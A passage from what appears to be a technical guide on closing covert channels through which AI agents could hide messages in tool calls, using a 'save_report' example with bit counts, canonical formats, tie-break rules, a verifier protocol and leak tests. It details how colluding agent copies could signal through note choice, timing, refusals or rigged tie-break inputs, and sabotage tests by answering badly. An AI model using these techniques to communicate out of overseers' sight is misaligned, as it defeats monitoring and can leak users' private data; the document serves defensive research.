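The bit count for spellings applies to actions too. If a secret has M equally likely values and the two instances have matched each value to a different valid action, a receiver that reads the action without error learns log₂ M bits, or 2 bits for the four notes. If the receiver misreads one note in a hundred, and is equally likely to mistake it for any of the other three, it still learns about 1.9 bits.

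Tailor presents log₂ M as a lower bound on the information such a choice reveals. It is also an upper bound, because the secret contains only log₂ M bits, so a strict "greater than" sign in this theorem would be wrong.

An active warden can't erase this kind of signal by tidying the message. Craver (1998), in *On Public-Key Steganography in the Presence of an Active Warden*, called a channel "supraliminal" if the warden can plainly see its information but can't modify it. Craver, Li and Yu, in *Protocols for data hiding in pseudo-random state*, give the example of a short message carried by the subject of a picture. A warden can add a lot of noise to a picture of a dog, but it will still show a dog. In a tool call, the folder and the note are like the subject of the picture, because changing them would change what the user gets.

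Craver, Li and colleagues (2008), in *A supraliminal channel in a videoconferencing application*, describe such channels as low-bitrate but robust to active wardens. Prose has the same weakness as tool calls. Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Hand and Brain*, found that paraphrasing a model's output while preserving its meaning leaves the model's choice of strategy intact.

### Tie-break rules

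A tie-break rule takes the choice away from the agent when several actions would serve equally well. If the four free rooms in the earlier booking example have the same number of seats and the same equipment, the agent can ask for "a free room at 14:00" without naming one, and the harness can book the first in alphabetical order. The choice of room then carries 0 bits instead of 2, and the user still gets an equally suitable room.

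Always taking the first option doesn't suit every case. If four servers can do the same job, this rule would overload the first and leave the others idle. A random choice would spread the work, but the random numbers have to be public so a reviewer can check them.

A randomness beacon, such as the drand service that Tailor cites, publishes a new random number at fixed times. The harness can hash this number together with the sequence number of the user's request, divide the result by four and use the remainder to pick a server. A remainder of 0 means the first server on the list, 1 the second, and so on. Anyone can look up the beacon's number and repeat the calculation.

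The rule fails if the agent can influence its inputs. An agent that already knows the beacon's number could leave a server off the list so that the remainder points to the one it wants, or retry until a new number picks that server. The harness should compile the list itself and use one number for each user request, however often the agent retries. If the work doesn't need to be spread across servers, alphabetical order is safer because there is no random number to manipulate.

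Someone also has to confirm that the options are equal. The Connect-4 organizers could have required programs to play the lowest-numbered of all equally good moves, but they would have had to analyse every position to enforce this. The rule might also have hurt honest players, because two moves that both draw against a perfect opponent can have different chances of beating a weak one.

### When only the agent knows which option is better

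The note in `save_report` is harder to choose by rule. Suppose the agent notices, while preparing the sales report, that two regional totals don't add up. The right note is "for review", but the harness can't detect this. A random tie-break would pick that note only one time in four, and a rule that leaves the note empty unless the user asks for one would never pick it. Tailor lists "tie-break mismatch" among the recurring ways constraints make an agent's work less accurate.

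If the agent chooses the note, the user benefits from what it noticed, but the 2 bits of slack remain. An observer who sees "for review" can't tell whether the agent found a problem or is sending a signal. Both could be true if the agent found problems in several reports and signaled through its choice of which one to flag.

Letting the agent decide which options are equally good doesn't help, because it could list only the note it wanted, leaving no tie to break. This can even make the leak worse if a shared log keeps the agent's list. Four notes have fifteen possible non-empty lists, so the list could carry 3.9 bits, compared with 2 bits for the choice of a single note.

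The best remedy is to turn the agent's private knowledge into something the harness can check. A short program could add up the regional totals and attach "for review" whenever they didn't match, so the agent would have no choice about when to attach the note. This works only for problems that somebody has foreseen, and only if the agent can't alter the figures to trigger the check.

For other problems, the agent can report its concern privately to the user, who then picks the note. This takes the user's time, and the user may accept whatever the agent suggests. The designer can also cut the list to two options, null and "for review", which leaves 1 bit, and count that bit against the agent's budget.

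### Tailor's protocol

Tailor's protocol combines tie-break rules with canonical formats and a record that others can audit. Its verifier, which the previous section introduced, decides which messages enter the shared transcript, the record on which other agents act. Each turn goes through these steps:

1. **Representation.** The agent's decision goes into a restricted intermediate representation, a small record with a fixed schema. For `save_report`, this could be the values of the five fields.
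2. **Tie-break.** If the policy would allow several records, a rule seeded by public randomness picks one.
3. **Rendering.** A fixed program turns the record into the message, so the agent can't vary the wording.
4. **Chaining.** The software puts the message in an envelope with the record, the tool and timing fields, the random seed, and hashes of the policy and the input. It also adds a hash that links the envelope to the last accepted one.
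5. **Proof.** The software attaches evidence that these values belong together. This can be a cryptographic proof or a signed statement from secure hardware.
6. **Admission.** The verifier puts the envelope in canonical form and checks the policy, seed, chain, record, remaining fields and proof, in that order.

The chain protects messages after the verifier has accepted them. If another program or a person rewrites an accepted message, its hash no longer matches the one in the next envelope, and the verifier stops. Tailor proposes that human reviewers' edits enter the transcript as separate events, with their own schema and place in the chain, because an informal correction could bypass the checks.

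A proof can only show that the software followed rules written as a program. In Tailor's notation, a fixed function computes the intermediate record from the permitted task information and the public randomness. If a function like this could make the whole decision, the record could reveal nothing about the agent's secret beyond what those inputs reveal, but the harness could then run the function and wouldn't need a model to decide. People use an agent because part of the decision needs judgement, and no proof can show that the agent used its judgement honestly.

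### The upper bound and its assumptions

Tailor's main theorem limits how much the accepted messages can reveal. Let S be the agents' hidden information, T the transcript of accepted messages, A the permitted task information and R the public randomness. Then

I(S; T | A, R) ≤ Σ I(S; Zₜ | Cₜ) + Σ Lₜ,

where the bar means "given" and both sums run over all turns t. Zₜ is the intermediate record at turn t, and Cₜ stands for everything already known at that point: the task information, the randomness and the earlier accepted messages. Lₜ is the residual budget, an allowance for leaks through timing, tool fields, the way text is split into tokens, and effects on the outside world.

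The proof has four steps:

1. The total leak is the sum of what each message adds to the earlier ones.
2. Each message depends only on the task information, the randomness, the record Zₜ and a leftover part that the verifier doesn't control. By the data-processing inequality, the message can't reveal more than these reveal together.
3. That amount splits into what the record reveals and what the leftover part adds.
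4. By assumption, the leftover part adds at most Lₜ.

Because each term takes the earlier messages into account, the bound still holds if the agents change their code as they go along.

Suppose an agent has 100 time slots and makes at most one `save_report` call in each. The note can carry up to 2 bits per call, and the choice of whether to call can carry 1 more bit per slot. If nothing else varies, the limit is 300 bits. If the harness sets the note, the limit falls to 100 bits, all from timing. Tailor recommends this kind of breakdown for deciding what to fix. The designer should tighten the schema or the tie-break rule if most of the leak comes from the record, and work on timing or tool effects if it comes from the residual channels.

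The fourth step is the weakest because the mathematics doesn't supply the residual budget, so someone has to estimate and declare it. If a reviewer overlooks a channel and enters zero for it, the formula gives a reassuring but false answer. Tailor suggests conservative estimates when it isn't clear whether two channels overlap.

The theorem also requires that every message pass through the verifier, and that the verifier and its canonicalization work correctly. Tailor leaves a compromised verifier and physical side channels out of scope. The bound also doesn't cover refused messages, since they never enter the transcript. If other agents can see the refusal codes, the designer has to count the bits those codes carry separately.

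### The cost of proofs

Proofs make the protocol slow. A turn with a proof takes a median of 27.53 seconds (95 percent finish within 28.08 seconds), while a turn without one takes 0.327 milliseconds. An agent that makes twenty calls in a row would wait about nine minutes if every turn had a proof, and about 83 seconds if only three did.

Tailor recommends full proofs for high-security work that can wait, and occasional proofs for interactive systems. In both cases, the verifier runs its other checks on every turn. If the software proves every sixth turn, an agent can count the turns and break the rules on the other five. Choosing the turns unpredictably prevents this, but a single violation would still have a five in six chance of falling on a turn without a proof.

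A company that trusts its own harness can get most of the benefit without proofs. The harness can apply the tie-break, write the canonical call and store the chain of hashes itself. These steps take very little time, and none of them depends on the agent's honesty.

### Why a small leak can do serious harm

Even a well-enforced limit may leave a few bits, like the 2 bits in the note. Schroeder de Witt argues that a leak this small can do more than a little harm when the sender is strategic, meaning that it can reason about which information would matter most to the receiver.

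Suppose an agent has access to a customer's complete medical record, which would take millions of bits to send. A leak in an ordinary program might reveal an arbitrary fragment, such as part of an old appointment time. A strategic agent could use one bit to reveal whether the customer has a particular diagnosis. The receiver has to know which question the bit answers, but if the receiver is another instance of the agent and the same question stands out to both, they don't have to use the channel to agree on it.

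Even if this is just compression, and capacity limits already allow for any code the two sides might use, a strategic sender picks which information to keep according to the harm it can do. Schroeder de Witt therefore accepts that the limits are correct as limits on information, but questions what people infer from them. Similarly, two instances that each know a set of possible joint plans could use one bit to choose between two of them. The bit reveals very little about any confidential record, but it may determine what both instances do next.

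A limit on capacity therefore supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of three conditions holds:

- **The sender isn't strategic.** This is reasonable for an ordinary billing program, which has no preference for damaging facts. It is hard to establish for a capable language model.
- **The two sides lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful fact.** Copies of a model often converge on the same answers without consulting each other, so this is risky to assume. Schroeder de Witt notes preliminary evidence that agreeing on a compatible scheme depends on shared artefacts, repeated interaction and common knowledge. A designer can restrict the first two.
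- **The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact.** A yes-or-no fact with even odds has 1 bit of entropy, so the 2 bits in the note are already too many. If the fact is true of only one customer in a hundred, its entropy is just 0.08 bits, and the limit would have to be lower still.

Schroeder de Witt's paper is a conceptual argument without experiments, so it doesn't show how often real agents would behave this way. It recommends designing systems in which any remaining communication can't cause unacceptable harm. For `save_report`, the company could withhold medical records from the agent that files sales reports, so that the agent can't leak them. It could also require a person's approval before the receiving agent takes any step that would be dangerous if that agent knew something it shouldn't.

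### The small message criterion

Security researchers noticed long ago that capacity is a poor measure for short secrets. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give an example in which the capacity is zero but the channel still works perfectly. The sender can transmit one bit each time it uses the channel. The first use takes 1 tick of a clock, the second 2 ticks, the third 4, and each later use takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits therefore takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, and the average rate is

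n / (2ⁿ − 1) bits per tick.

As n grows, this rate approaches zero, which is the channel's long-run capacity. But a 4-bit message still gets through without error in 15 ticks. A channel that sends 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards also has zero capacity.

Moskowitz and Kang proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. It defines which messages are tolerable by their length in bits, the time they take to send and the fidelity with which they arrive. The designer can tighten the criterion for more sensitive information.

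Suppose a company wants to prevent anyone from sending a 10-bit message through `save_report` in less than a week. With one slot an hour and the five possibilities per slot counted earlier, a sender needs only five hours, because five slots have 5⁵ = 3,125 patterns and there are 1,024 possible messages. A budget of 60 bits a day wouldn't stop this, although it may sound strict.

Cutting the schedule to four slots a week leaves 625 patterns, too few to send every 10-bit message reliably. But if the sender used each pattern for a different message, the receiver could still identify the right message up to 61 percent of the time (625 out of 1,024). Whether that is acceptable depends on the fidelity the company has set. Three slots would lower the figure to 12 percent, but a finance team that saves ten reports a day couldn't work with so few.

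The criterion covers how long a message is and how reliably it arrives, while Schroeder de Witt's argument concerns what the sender would put in it. Together they imply that very short messages are the hardest to defend against. If communicating a single yes-or-no fact would do serious harm, the criterion has to rule out even a reliable 1-bit message. For most useful tools, that means removing the channel or keeping the fact from the agent.

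### Harm that takes many bits

Limiting capacity is still useful because many secrets are long. Moskowitz and Kang consider capacity a suitable measure for very long files sent over a long time. Schroeder de Witt accepts that ordinary capacity reduction can work when the harm is spread across many bits of a record.

A customer database with 10,000 entries of 100 bytes each contains 8 million bits. An agent limited to 60 bits a day would need about 365 years to send it all. Even if compression made the file a hundred times smaller, sending it would take more than three years. If the agent could write a free-text note of 1,314 bits in every hourly slot, it could send the full database in about eight and a half months.

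For secrets of medium length, a capacity limit works best when the secrets also expire. A random 256-bit encryption key can't be compressed, so an agent with 60 bits of capacity saved up and 60 more arriving each day would need a little over three days to send one. If the company replaces its keys every day, the agent can send at most 120 bits of any key before it expires, and the receiver would still have to guess the other 136.

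## Testing the format and putting it into service

The final version of `save_report` leaves 2 bits per call only if the software meets its specification. Three tests check the normalizer and need no language model. A fourth test sends random bits through the whole system and measures how many arrive.

### Testing the normalizer

The reviewer starts by writing one valid call in every equivalent way. The final format has five arguments, which can stand in 120 orders. The four tags can stand in 24 orders, and the priority has three common spellings. That makes

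120 × 24 × 3 = 8,640 texts,

and the normalizer should return the same bytes for all of them. At the median speed that *Faramesh* reported, this takes less than four seconds. White space and string escapes have no fixed limit, so the reviewer adds them at random.

The reviewer also has to check that the normalizer keeps different actions apart. The schema allows four folders, two formats, five priorities, 70 sets of four tags and four notes, which makes 11,200 possible actions, so the normalizer should produce 11,200 different outputs. Trying all 8,640 spellings of every action means testing about 97 million texts, which would take around eleven hours on one machine. This test covers every case for these kinds of variation. If the schema had allowed a free eight-character filename, the reviewer could only have tried a sample.

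The next test feeds each output back into the normalizer, which should leave it unchanged. A failure often means that a rule stops too early. For example, a rule for a text field might replace each pair of spaces with one space, in a single pass. Four spaces become two, and it would take another pass to make them one. A text with four spaces and a text with one space still come out differently, and the difference can carry a signal. A normalizer that never changes anything also passes, so this test can't replace the respelling test.

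Comparing two parsers requires strange inputs, which ordinary traffic rarely contains. The reviewer can take a valid call and change one thing at a time: repeat a key, capitalize it, add a null character to it, use a very large integer or cut the text off halfway. The harness's parser and the tool's parser should either both read the same action or both reject the input. Each input that they handle differently goes into a permanent collection of test cases. Tailor recommends a similar collection in which each case breaks exactly one rule, so that a failure shows which check is missing.

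### Sending random bits

The last test needs a sender and a receiver that cooperate, as the threat model assumes. Both can be short programs. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* describes a procedure that also suits tool calls:

1. A generator draws random bits from a recorded starting value, so that anyone can repeat the test.
2. The sender expresses the bits through one of the freedoms in the audit table, such as the order of the tags.
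3. The calls pass through the complete system, including the logs.
4. The receiver, which knows the code, looks at one trace and guesses each bit.
5. The reviewer compares the guesses with the original bits.

The reviewer should repeat this for every trace that another agent can read, since a tidy log and a raw log may give different results.

The test also needs controls. With the normalizer off, the receiver should recover every bit. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026), a study of defences against hidden messages in model-written text, ran this check on all 423 of its test messages. Without it, a sender that never worked would make the defence look successful. With the normalizer on, a sender that uses the choice of note should still get its 2 bits through, because the format leaves that choice open. If the receiver can't read those bits, something is wrong with the test.

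### Measuring the leak

Mutual information measures how much the receiver's guesses reveal about the bits. If X is the bit sent and Y is the bit read, then

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

Here p(x, y) is the share of trials in which the sender sent x and the receiver read y, and the sum covers all combinations of x and y. The fraction compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if the guesses were unrelated to the bits. For random bits, the result is 1 if the receiver is always right and 0 if its guesses are unrelated to the bits sent.

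Suppose a test with 1,200 random bits gives these results:

| | Read as 0 | Read as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent 0 | 330 | 270 |
| Sent 1 | 270 | 330 |

The receiver is right 55 percent of the time. Each correct combination makes up 0.275 of the trials and each wrong one 0.225, compared with 0.25 for pure guessing. The estimate is therefore

2 × 0.275 × log₂ 1.1 + 2 × 0.225 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.0072 bits.

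This estimate is too high on average. Luck nearly always makes such a table slightly uneven, and any unevenness raises the figure. The Miller-Madow correction subtracts the average error, which for a table with r rows and c columns and N trials is about

(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2).

In the example, the correction is 0.0006 bits, which leaves 0.0066. At that rate, even the best code would need about 150 attempts to deliver one bit reliably.

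If the test had used only 120 bits, with 33 and 27 in place of 330 and 270, the first estimate would still have been 0.0072, but the correction would have been ten times as large, leaving 0.0012.

The reviewer can check whether luck alone would explain a result by multiplying the uncorrected estimate by 2N ln 2. When the bits and the guesses are unrelated, the product for a two-by-two table approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which has an average of 1. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) reports simulations in which this approximation already worked well with 50 samples, where the average was 1.05. For the test with 120 bits, the product is 1.2, and luck gives a value at least that high 27 percent of the time. For 1,200 bits, the product is 12.0, and luck gives a value at least that high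 about once in 2,000 tests.

Metere advises against calculating the leak from the receiver's accuracy alone, because accuracy on a closed channel rarely comes out at exactly 50 percent, so the formula gives a small leak where there is none. With mutual information, a receiver that always reads the same value produces a table with a single column, so both the correction and the estimate are zero.

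Tailor mainly uses decoder advantage, which is how much more often the receiver guesses correctly than it would by always naming the most likely answer. In the example, that is 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05. This measure is easy to understand but can miss a leak. Suppose one customer in ten has a certain condition, and a particular note lets the receiver raise its estimate for a customer to four in ten. The best guess is still "no", so the advantage is zero even though the note revealed a lot.

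### How many trials are enough

A test with too few trials makes almost any channel look closed. Tailor gives a rough rule for the number needed to detect an advantage of Δ when the reviewer accepts a false alarm with probability α:

n ≈ ln(1/α) / Δ².

With both values at 0.05, n is about 1,200. Detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes about 30,000 trials. The rule leaves out a constant factor, so it gives only the order of magnitude.

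The reviewer should set the number of trials before the test begins. Engineers who test cryptographic hardware plan this way too. *Does My Device Leak Information?* (Mather, Oswald and colleagues, 2013) analyses in advance how much evidence three common leakage tests need. The trials also have to be independent. If one arrangement of tags carries four bits, those bits tend to succeed or fail together, so the reviewer should count each call, rather than each bit, as a trial.

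Testing secrets with many possible values takes much larger samples. Lee, Minocha and Böhme (2025) note that existing statistical methods ideally need a sample containing every combination of secret and visible output. A test with 16 possible secrets and 16 possible outputs has 256 combinations. With 1,200 trials, the uncorrected estimate would average about 0.14 bits even if the channel were completely closed. *Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow* (2018) recommends reporting a 95 percent confidence interval with the corrected estimate, which makes a weak test easy to recognize.

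Even a very large test measures only what one receiver learned from one code. Another code and receiver might do better, so the result is a lower bound on the channel's capacity, while the count from the audit is an upper bound. For key order, the respelling test brings the upper bound to zero, so sending random bits does little more than check that the normalizer is in the path.

Measurement matters more where nobody can list all the possibilities. Chatzikokolakis, Chothia and Guha, for example, developed a statistical test for zero leakage and applied it to a server that forwards anonymous email. They recorded the server's traffic to see whether the timing and size of outgoing messages revealed their destinations.

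### Metere's text benchmark

Metere tested the egress filter described earlier with random bits. The benchmark has a working sender and receiver for each channel. Each text channel had 20 trials in both the default mode, where some rules only log their findings, and the full enforcement mode. The table shows how much each mode reduced the information that got through.

| Channel | Default mode | Full enforcement |
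|---|---|---|
| Order of JSON keys | 100% | 100% |
| Invisible characters, text-direction marks and look-alike letters (four channels) | 100% | 100% |
| White space | 0% | 100% |
| Repeated punctuation, synonyms and encoded blocks (three channels) | 0% | 100% |
| Timing | Not applied | 100% |
| Reported mean | 60.2% | 100% |

The filter sorts JSON keys as soon as it is installed, so key order could not carry hidden signals in either mode. White space could still carry them until full enforcement began.

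The mean of 60.2 percent is a poor guide to how well the default mode protects a system, because a sender who knows the filter would use white space and lose nothing. The figure is also hard to reproduce, because the paper describes it as a mean over eleven channels but lists ten, and the nine default values it prints average 55.6 percent.

The paper doesn't state how many bits each secret contained, so readers can't tell how small a leak 20 trials could have revealed. The omission hardly matters for sorted keys, because the output is the same whatever order the sender picks. It matters more for rules that remove only part of the variation.

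Metere wrote both the filter and the senders and receivers that tested it, and Metere's company, Enclawed, makes the software. An outside team might have tried signals that the filter's designer hadn't thought of. Metere encourages readers to add channels and rerun the benchmark. For a tool-call format, the reviewer can add one channel for every row of the audit table. The filter alone would not be enough for tool calls, because it doesn't inspect structured blocks or the data in a message's envelope.

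### Tailor's experiments

Tailor tested the Llama and Qwen models mentioned earlier, alone and in mixed groups, on six families of tasks: group decisions, negotiation, planning, summarization, tool use and one labelled TEPS. The tests used at least twelve sets of tasks and seven random seeds.

Tailor tested two treatments besides the four in the earlier table. In that table, the decoder's advantage fell from 0.315 for raw messages to 0.241 after paraphrasing and 0.000 with a strict schema. When the system only audited messages, the advantage stayed at 0.315, because auditing alone blocks no signals. An "overseer", a gate with fixed rules, also reduced the advantage to 0.000, but agents completed only 68.8 percent of tasks exactly, compared with 83.3 percent under the schema.

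The results for separate families look less reassuring:

| Task family | Decoder advantage | Tasks completed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 0.024 | 92.0% |
| Group decisions | 0.036 | 98.2% |
| Tool use | 0.131 | 60.1% |
| TEPS | 0.256 | 84.2% |
| Negotiation | 0.345 | 84.2% |
| Planning | 0.345 | 67.0% |

These figures average about 0.19, so they can't be a breakdown of the schema's 0.000. Tailor doesn't name the treatment that produced them, so they don't show that a schema leaves an advantage of 0.131 in tool use, or that it reduces that advantage to zero. The table does support Tailor's explanation that planning is harder to protect because it offers many acceptable choices. A reviewer should test each tool separately, since a good average can hide one that leaks.

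Tailor also ran a program that searched for better ways to signal. The program tried at least 15 strategies over at least 60 training steps, and lost points for damaging the agents' work or attracting attention. Its greatest decoder advantage was 0.05, but the "worst-case leakage proxy" was 2.585 bits, which equals log₂ 6, the capacity of a free choice among six options.

A receiver that learned 2.585 bits about a secret with six equally likely values would always guess it correctly, for an advantage of 0.83. The two results therefore can't both describe what the same decoder recovered in the same trials. Most likely, the proxy reflects how much information the available choices could carry, while the advantage reflects how much of it the tested decoder read. The 2.585 figure is safer for setting a bit budget.

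A similar gap appears in Tailor's strictest tests, where the advantage was 0.0000 but the mutual-information estimate was as high as 0.0636 bits. Some of that may be because small samples push the estimate up. It could also be real information that wasn't enough to change the decoder's best guess.

The models in these experiments have 7 or 8 billion parameters and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The search only combined kinds of signals that Tailor had supplied. Such a test can prove that a channel is open, but a stronger model might find a signal where these models found none. Tailor limits the conclusions to the tested models, tasks and attackers. It also reports that once the spelling channels were closed, the search quickly moved to choices among valid actions and details of tool arguments.

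A test sender should be free to switch channels. Dimgba and Williams let one sender change to another kind of signal whenever a message failed. Across 48 conversations, it got 19 bits through in the last round, compared with 10 for a sender that never changed. The difference wasn't statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons, so it is only weak evidence. They also warn that part of a message may have leaked even if the receiver fails to recover all of it.

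### Measuring what the receiver can use

Mutual information counts a harmless bit and a dangerous bit equally. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, proposed in February 2026 to measure how useful a message is to those who can decode it. They compare two readers on the same task. The receiver may know the hidden code, and the "sentinel" is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Each does the task with and without the message, and the steganographic gap is

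(receiver's gain from the message) − (sentinel's gain from the message).

To apply this to `save_report`, a reviewer could tell the agent the result of a coin toss, ask it to file a report, and show the call to two other models. Suppose another copy of the agent then guesses the toss correctly 60 percent of the time, while a model from a different company stays at 50 percent. The gains are 10 points and 0, so the gap is 10 points. If the note "for review" helps both models equally to predict that the report contains an error, the gap is zero, because the note gives useful information that anyone can understand.

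In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained models to use code words while keeping track of a coin. When the sentinel didn't know the code words, up to 92 percent of the message's usefulness was available only to the receiver. This gap in usefulness was close to zero when the sentinel and receiver were the same model. In a simulated loan task, a model conveyed its decision through the tone of a summary. An untrained model could read the tone just as well, so the gap wasn't positive.

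A single decisive bit can produce a large gap, so the measure fits the argument about small leaks made by Schroeder de Witt, who co-wrote the paper. The measure doesn't require a record of normal messages, and it can work even when the message shows no statistical sign of a hidden code.

The measure depends heavily on the task the reviewer picks. In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the words in models' reasoning but left the numbers readable. The gap for solving the original problems stayed near zero, but the gap for noticing certain remarks in the text rose sharply. Likewise, a reviewer who asks only about coins won't find a signal about passwords. The receiver can also defeat the test by answering badly on purpose or by using the information only after the test ends.

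The choice of sentinel also affects the gap. In a test with encoded reasoning, sentinels from the receiver's own model family showed smaller gaps than sentinels from a newer family, perhaps because they could partly read the code. A sentinel closely related to the agent may therefore make a hidden signal look public, while a much weaker one can create a gap just by failing to understand an ordinary message. Using several sentinels makes both mistakes easier to spot.

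### From logging to enforcement

A new normalizer may refuse calls that the company needs, so its operators will usually want to run it in logging mode first. In this mode, the original calls go through while the normalizer records what it would have rewritten or refused. If it records no wrongful refusals in 300 calls, the true rate is probably below 1 percent. A finance team that files ten reports a day needs a month to collect that many calls.

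Logging gives no protection in the meantime, as Metere's default mode and Tailor's audit-only results show. Acting only on suspicious messages can be almost as weak. Dimgba and Williams stopped 103 of 104 messages hidden in the choice of synonyms when they rewrote every message, but only one when they rewrote just those that a cautious detector flagged. With a more sensitive detector they stopped 72, but they also altered 35 of 104 texts that contained no hidden message.

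A tool-call normalizer doesn't need a detector, because putting an innocent call's keys in order does no harm. Metere's rollout follows the same reasoning: rules that lose nothing apply immediately, and the others start in logging mode. For `save_report`, the company could proceed in four stages:

1. **Harmless rewriting.** From the first day, the harness fixes the key order, white space, number spelling and tag order.
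2. **Refusals.** After a clean month of logs, the harness starts refusing duplicate keys and undeclared fields.
3. **Changes that users notice.** The harness begins to assign filenames, offers only the fixed notes and releases calls in time slots.
4. **Enforcement at the server.** The server refuses any call that isn't already in canonical form.

Tailor advises teams that adopt controls in stages to claim only what the current controls support. After the first stage, for example, the format still has no fixed limit, because an agent can add undeclared fields.

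Each release should have a version number that covers the schema, the normalizer, the parsers and the test results. Later changes affect different parts of the evidence:

| What changes | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Tool or schema | The bit count and all tests |
| Normalizer, parser or server library | Respelling, normalizing twice, comparing parsers and sending random bits |
| Logs or storage | Sending random bits, for each trace that changed |
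| The agent's model | Tests with model-written calls, including the usefulness test and task accuracy |

Tailor treats a new model as a security-relevant change because it may word messages and use tools differently. The new model can't add to the number of forms the format accepts, so the note can still carry only 2 bits, but two copies of the model may be better at agreeing on what the notes mean. Tailor also reruns the software checks after a model change, most of which take seconds.

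Tailor also sets the pass marks before each round of tests and counts missing or damaged results as failures. Between rounds, operators can track how often the normalizer rejects calls and why. A sudden change may mean that the agents' work has changed or that a client is bypassing the harness.

### The final count for save_report

The table compares the first version of the tool with the final one, for a user who has specified everything except the filename and the note.

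| Freedom | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arguments and form of the empty note | 10.6 bits | 0 |
| Order of the four tags | 4.6 bits | 0 |
| Spelling of the priority | 1.6 bits | 0 |
| White space and string escapes | No fixed limit | 0 |
| Undeclared arguments | No fixed limit | 0 |
| Filename | 41.4 bits | 0 |
| Choice or text of the note | No fixed limit | 2 bits |
| Total | About 58 bits, plus three entries without a limit | 2 bits |

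The 2-bit figure holds only if the agent files the report as the user asked. An agent willing to use the wrong folder, format, priority or tags could pick any of the 11,200 valid actions, and that choice can carry 13.5 bits. If the harness copies the folder and format from the user's menu, 1,400 actions remain, or 10.5 bits. The user may notice a wrong priority or tag, but perhaps only after another agent has read the call.

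Refusals and empty time slots also add to the total. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* counts a refusal as one more possible output, so a checkpoint with D permitted outputs can pass at most log₂(D + 1) bits per call. If there is one slot an hour and the agent otherwise follows the request, an observer could see an empty slot, a refusal or one of the four notes. These six outcomes can carry 2.6 bits per slot, or 62 bits a day, slightly more than the allowance of 60. If the harness makes a refused call look like an empty slot to other agents, the daily total returns to the 56 bits counted earlier.
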